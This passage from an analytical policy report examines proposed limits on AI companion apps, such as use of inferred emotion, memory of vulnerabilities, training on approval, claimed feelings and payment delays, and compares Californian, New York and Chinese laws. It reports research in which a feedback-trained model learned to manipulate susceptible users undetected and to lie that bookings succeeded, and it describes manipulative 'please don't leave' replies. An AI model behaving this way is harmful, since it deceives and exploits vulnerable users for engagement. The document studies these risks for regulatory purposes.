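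Proving this would be difficult even with good records, because Article 5 depends on what people would have decided without the manipulation. A comparison group can show how many extra people chose a sponsored book, but not which people would otherwise have chosen another. A regulator could rely on the words "reasonably likely" and use an experiment to show that a system tends to cause harm. But ethics rules stop researchers from exposing people to significant harm, so experiments can test the most serious cases least directly.

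## Limits on what a model may infer, remember and be trained to pursue

A companion app could follow every limit on what it says and still select which users to sell to, time the pitch for when they are weakest, and record what worked. Some limits therefore apply earlier, to what a model may infer about people, what it may store, what its makers reward in training, and how quickly it helps someone act.

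Suppose a man who lives alone has talked to a companion app most nights for a year. At half past midnight, upset because his daughter has cancelled a visit, he types that a woman he met online three weeks ago is stranded abroad and needs $3,000 tonight. He has never seen her. He is about to send the money and asks the app for advice. The company that runs the app would earn a commission if he took out a quick loan. An honest reply would say that the request resembles a common fraud and suggest that he call his bank before paying.

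### Using inferred emotion only to help

The app can hardly avoid detecting that the man is upset, so a workable limit has to cover how it uses that information. The limit would allow the app to soften its tone or suggest waiting, but not to time a loan offer to his distress or store a label such as "agrees to things when lonely". This would interrupt the adaptive loop by preventing a guess about someone's mood from determining the sales pitch.

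The covert-sensing experiment comes closest to testing this limit directly. Its chatbot was less persuasive without the covert adaptation, but this is weak support for the limit because the study was small and removed all of the adaptation, whereas the limit would allow the helpful kind. Wei and colleagues recommend letting people inspect how a system adapts to their signals and offering them a mode with no sensing.

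An auditor could check compliance by having simulated users make the same request, some calmly and some in distress. If the distressed users received more loan offers, the app would be using their distress to sell.

A ban on all emotional inference would have much greater drawbacks. In 2025, an early version of a California bill came close to such a ban for children by prohibiting AI systems that assess their emotional state, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 1064*. A chatbot that could not assess emotional state would struggle to recognise a suicidal teenager. Senators narrowed the bill considerably and the governor vetoed it, according to the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025).

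The EU AI Act's rules on emotion recognition leave out most text chatbots. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a voice, a face or a heart rate. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude inferences from the content of written text. The man's app would therefore fall outside the definition while he types, but could fall within it if it analysed his voice.

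Even for systems that meet the definition, the outright ban, which has applied since February 2025, covers only workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Elsewhere, the Act as adopted requires companies that use such a system to tell the people exposed to it, starting in August 2026. It also classes these systems as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, although in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those duties. None of the emotion-recognition rules specifically forbids a company to use an inferred emotion to sell something.

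### Restricting memory of vulnerabilities

The app can learn in one conversation that the man is lonely tonight, and over a year that he gives in when he is afraid of losing someone. A limit on memory would take away that longer-term knowledge and make a long-standing companion more like a stranger.

There is little evidence that this would reduce a model's influence. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, access to earlier chats had little effect on attachment. In the *Levers* experiments, giving the model information about a person in advance added less than half a point to the change in opinion. But neither study tested whether remembering a person's particular weakness helps a model sell them something. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that memory had sometimes made flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

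The drawback of forgetting is easier to see. Suppose the man told the app last spring that he had lost $2,000 to another woman he met online. If the app had forgotten this, it could not use the loss as its best argument for caution. Some users also grieve when a companion loses its memory of them.

It therefore seems better to restrict what a company may use memory for than to erase everything. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces a new California law that does some of this for children. From July 2027, companies must switch off companion chatbots' "persistent conversational memory" for under-18s unless a parent changes the setting. The restriction does not apply to information needed to keep the child safe. Users aged 16 or 17 can return to old conversations, as long as the company doesn't use them to build a lasting profile. Companies also may not sell personal information gathered from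 children through the chatbot, or use what children say about themselves to target advertising, except for interest they express in a product during the session.

For an adult, a similar rule might let the app remember the earlier fraud and the daughter's name, but not record which appeals persuade him. However, the same fact can serve both purposes. Knowing that he sends money when he feels abandoned gives the app a reason to warn him, but could also help a seller persuade him. The company would have to keep such facts away from the part of its system that chooses offers, and an auditor would need access to check this.

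Letting users delete their data respects their wishes but protects only those who use the option. A lonely man may not use it because he wants the app to remember him. Deleting a chat also does not undo what a model has learned from training on it.

### Not training on time spent or momentary approval

A model can learn to exploit people without being told to. The man wants to hear that his new relationship is real, so he may rate "follow your heart" above a warning about fraud. If a company trains a model on such ratings, the model may learn to encourage people like him.

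Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. They repeated three steps:

1. The model replied to users played by another language model.
2. The simulated users responded with the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
3. The researchers trained the model to write more replies like the popular ones and fewer like the unpopular ones.

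In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave a thumbs-up if it encouraged them. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage them. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, it learned to encourage those users and still gave the rest proper advice. It recognised them from background information that hinted at traits such as gullibility or dependence on the chatbot. The researchers report that the result also held without those hints.

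This could make the problem hard to find. The model would behave well in tests on ordinary users, and a model trained with 2% of its users susceptible scored no worse than the original on standard tests of flattery and toxicity.

Two attempted fixes had mixed results. Adding safety examples improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up to 75% of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better overall, but had a side effect in a setting where a booking tool always failed. The model trained without this filter learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded. Filtering stopped the lying, but the model was still rewarded for pleasing people and learned to nudge them out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such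 weather.

The experiment is good evidence that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but not that it usually does. The researchers simulated the users and chose what those users would reward. They saw similar effects in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, but these models all date from 2024. The training covered only one or two exchanges at a time, so the experiment did not test what a model learns when its makers reward months of use.

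Two real cases suggest that such training has effects outside simulations. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it excessively flattering. OpenAI said that several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Irvine and colleagues reported in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) that choosing the replies most likely to keep people chatting lengthened conversations on the companion app Chai by up to 70%. In the later audit of farewells, Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five apps that produced any. Rewarding engagement may therefore not always lead to needy goodbyes, although Chai could have changed its methods by then.

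This limit has a drawback, because developers also use ratings to learn which replies people find useful. Paid raters could supply some of that information. As Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually has no information about a paid rater, so it cannot single out the gullible ones. It could still learn tricks that work on raters in general. Developers could also ask users for ratings later. The man might give "follow your heart" a very different score a week after the money had gone.

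### Not claiming needs or hurt feelings to hold a user

If the man says he is logging off to send the money, the app could reply that it will be heartbroken if he leaves it for her. A ban on such claims would stop a company from using them to make him feel obliged to stay.

In the farewell experiments, people stayed a little longer when the chatbot claimed to need them than when it said a neutral goodbye, though feelings of guilt did not explain the difference. Hinting that it had one more thing to say kept them longer than claiming to need them did. Because the hint claims no feelings, a company could use it and still comply with the ban.

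China's rules on companion services avoid this loophole, and would rule out both the plea and the hint, because they regulate how a provider responds when a user asks to leave. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the provider must stop promptly and may not obstruct the user by continuing the interaction.

A broader limit would reduce warmth in general. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a colder model slightly reduced reliance without measurably harming wellbeing. But people found it less engaging, and an average result is weak evidence about someone who has hardly anyone else to talk to. The warm versions also joked and confided in people, so the trial does not isolate the effect of claimed feelings.

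Chatbots outside companion apps also make such claims. Nicolaus (2026), in *KI-Chatbots*, describes an investigation by Germany's federation of consumer organisations in which ChatGPT told a 13-year-old "That makes me sad to read" (translated from German). Snapchat's My AI wrote that it was delighted when it could help.

Neither remark is a plea to stay, so the narrow ban would allow both. SB 1119 goes further for children, requiring companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming it can feel emotion. A chatbot can comply and still be kind, for example by saying "That sounds painful". An adult who enjoys a story with a sentimental character might reasonably want an exception for fiction, but the character should still let them leave the conversation.

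A plea such as "please don't leave me" might also help the man by keeping him talking until he changed his mind, which would save him $3,000. On the process view it would still be manipulation, and it would deepen the dependence that made him easy to keep in the conversation. The app should try an honest warning first, although it is unclear whether a warning or a plea would work better.

### Slowing down decisions made in distress

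Fear appeals have larger effects on one-time acts than on habits, and a bank transfer is a one-time act that may take less than a minute. A delay gives the feeling time to fade and the man time to ask someone else. The app could suggest waiting until morning and offer to help him write down questions for the woman. If it had access to his bank account, it could also hold the payment until he confirmed it the next day.

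Experiments on dividing money give mixed support for delay. In *Let Me Sleep on It* (2011), Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel used the same kind of take-it-or-leave-it offer as Andrade and Ariely. Fewer than 20% of people accepted a low offer when they had to answer at once, compared with 60% to 80% after a wait of about ten minutes. But an earlier study by Ronald Bosman, Joep Sonnemans and Marcel Zeelenberg (2001) found that a one-hour wait made no difference.

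Evidence also comes from decisions with far higher stakes. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin (2017) compared American states before and after waiting periods for buying handguns took effect, and estimated that these laws reduced gun homicides by about 17%. None of these studies involved a chatbot or a fraudster who could keep applying pressure.

That difference matters because the woman can keep sending messages all night. The app could also undermine the delay by promoting its loan while he waits. A useful rule would stop the app from promoting anything connected with the payment until the delay was over.

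Delay would be harmful if his daughter really were stranded. The wait should therefore depend on how large and how reversible the payment is, and the man should be able to end it, perhaps after speaking to his bank. He could also choose the rule himself in advance, while calm, so that the delay enforced his own wishes. Outside chatbots, British banks have been able since October 2024 to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than before if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

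Break reminders are a weaker way of slowing people down. Existing laws require them after two or three hours of continuous use. If the man opened the app at 12:30 a.m. and paid at 1:15 a.m., he would not see one before paying. The best evidence for reminders comes from gambling, where a 2021 meta-analysis by Bjørseth and colleagues found that pop-up messages had a moderate average effect on behaviour. Gambling messages often interrupt the risky act, which suggests that a chatbot's reminders should depend on what the user is about to do as well as how long they have been online.

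### What companion-app laws require

California's SB 243 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Companion Chatbots (SB 243) enters into force with grace period*. *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) requires companies to have a procedure for dealing with talk of suicide, and to say that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might be misled. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user to take a break at least every three hours.

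SB 243 places no limits on emotional inference, memory, training aims or payments. An earlier draft would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more, according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis. The final version would do almost nothing for the man, since he is an adult, is not suicidal and already knows he is talking to a machine.

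SB 1119, signed on 10 September 2026, covers much more, but mainly for children. It sets default time limits of one hour per session and two hours per day, in addition to the limits on memory and claimed emotions. Companies must take reasonable measures to prevent chatbots from discouraging breaks, flattering children excessively, or presenting purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reports that OpenAI supported the law. The law does not directly restrict what companies reward in training.

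Adults could benefit indirectly, because a company that does not determine users' ages must apply the children's protections to everyone. The law also seems to leave a gap. It deletes SB 243's rules for minors, including the break reminder, without delaying the deletion. New California laws normally take effect on 1 January, so the old reminder would disappear six months before the main replacements begin in July 2027.

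New York's companion law has applied since November 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* lists it with SB 243 among the first of its kind. As enacted, the law requires a procedure for detecting signs of suicide or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. It also requires reminders to adults and children, at least every three hours of continuous use, that the companion is not human. The law defines companions partly by their memory of past conversations and their unprompted questions about feelings, but it restricts neither, and it has no rule about training aims or payments.

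China's measures, in force since 15 July 2026, come closest to covering the man's situation. According to City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), providers may not design a service with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or making users dependent. They also may not psychologically manipulate people into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. If a provider discovers that a user faces a major financial loss, it must step in to help and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

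For the man, that could mean a call to his daughter in the middle of the night. The call might save his money, but he might also stop confiding in the app. The measures require a provider to infer emotions so that it can recognise extreme distress and signs of dependence, but they do not specifically stop it from using the same inferences to choose offers. Users can copy or delete their chats, and providers generally need separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information from those chats. But the measures set no general limit on how long a provider may remember a user's vulnerability, do not expressly ban an app from claiming hurt feelings, and require no delay before a payment.

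The special protections depend mainly on age. Dong and Wang (2026), two legal scholars at Xiamen University, criticise the regulatory approach for relying on a single standard of vulnerability and propose considering people's mental state. For example, a healthy 45-year-old may be vulnerable only on the night his daughter cancels on him. Fines are also low, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), although regulators can order a service to stop.

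The measures exclude work assistants, customer service and question-answering tools that do not provide sustained emotional interaction. It is not entirely clear whether they cover general-purpose chatbots, which many people use for company. Strict rules may also interrupt relationships that users value. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, three major Chinese AI services, had recently announced that they were suspending their AI agent features, but it does not give a reason. A provider that closes a companion service must notify users, in advance where possible, but the measures do not require it to keep the companion available.

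### How the limits compare

The table shows the evidence on whether each limit on speech and design reduces each of five sources of influence. Content means the facts and arguments a model gives, and timing means its choice of when to press for a decision. "Experiment" means a study with a language model tested the limit or a close substitute, and the entry notes any important qualification. "Inferred" means other evidence or the way the limit works gives reason to expect less influence. "Untested" means no study described so far tested the combination or gives much reason to expect an effect.

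A ban on hidden aims has an entry in every column because it removes the motive for using any of the five sources against the user. But it is only as reliable as the audit that looks for those aims, and it does not cover motives a model picks up in training.

| Limit | Content | Arousal | Adaptation | Relationship | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban named tactics | Untested | Experiment: little effect | Untested | Untested | Inferred |
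| Require accuracy | Experiment | Inferred | Untested | Inferred | Inferred |
| Disclose hidden aims | Experiment: mixed results | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Forbid hidden aims | Experiment | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred |
| Require emotions to fit the facts | Untested | Inferred | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Use inferred emotion only to help | Untested | Inferred | Experiment: weak evidence | Untested | Inferred |
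| Restrict memory of vulnerabilities | Untested | Untested | Experiment: small effect | Experiment: little effect | Inferred |
| Do not train on time spent or approval | Experiment: simulated users | Untested | Experiment: simulated users | Inferred | Untested |
| Do not claim needs or hurt feelings | Untested | Untested | Untested | Experiment: small effect | Untested |
| Delay hard-to-reverse decisions | Untested | Inferred | Untested | Untested | Inferred |
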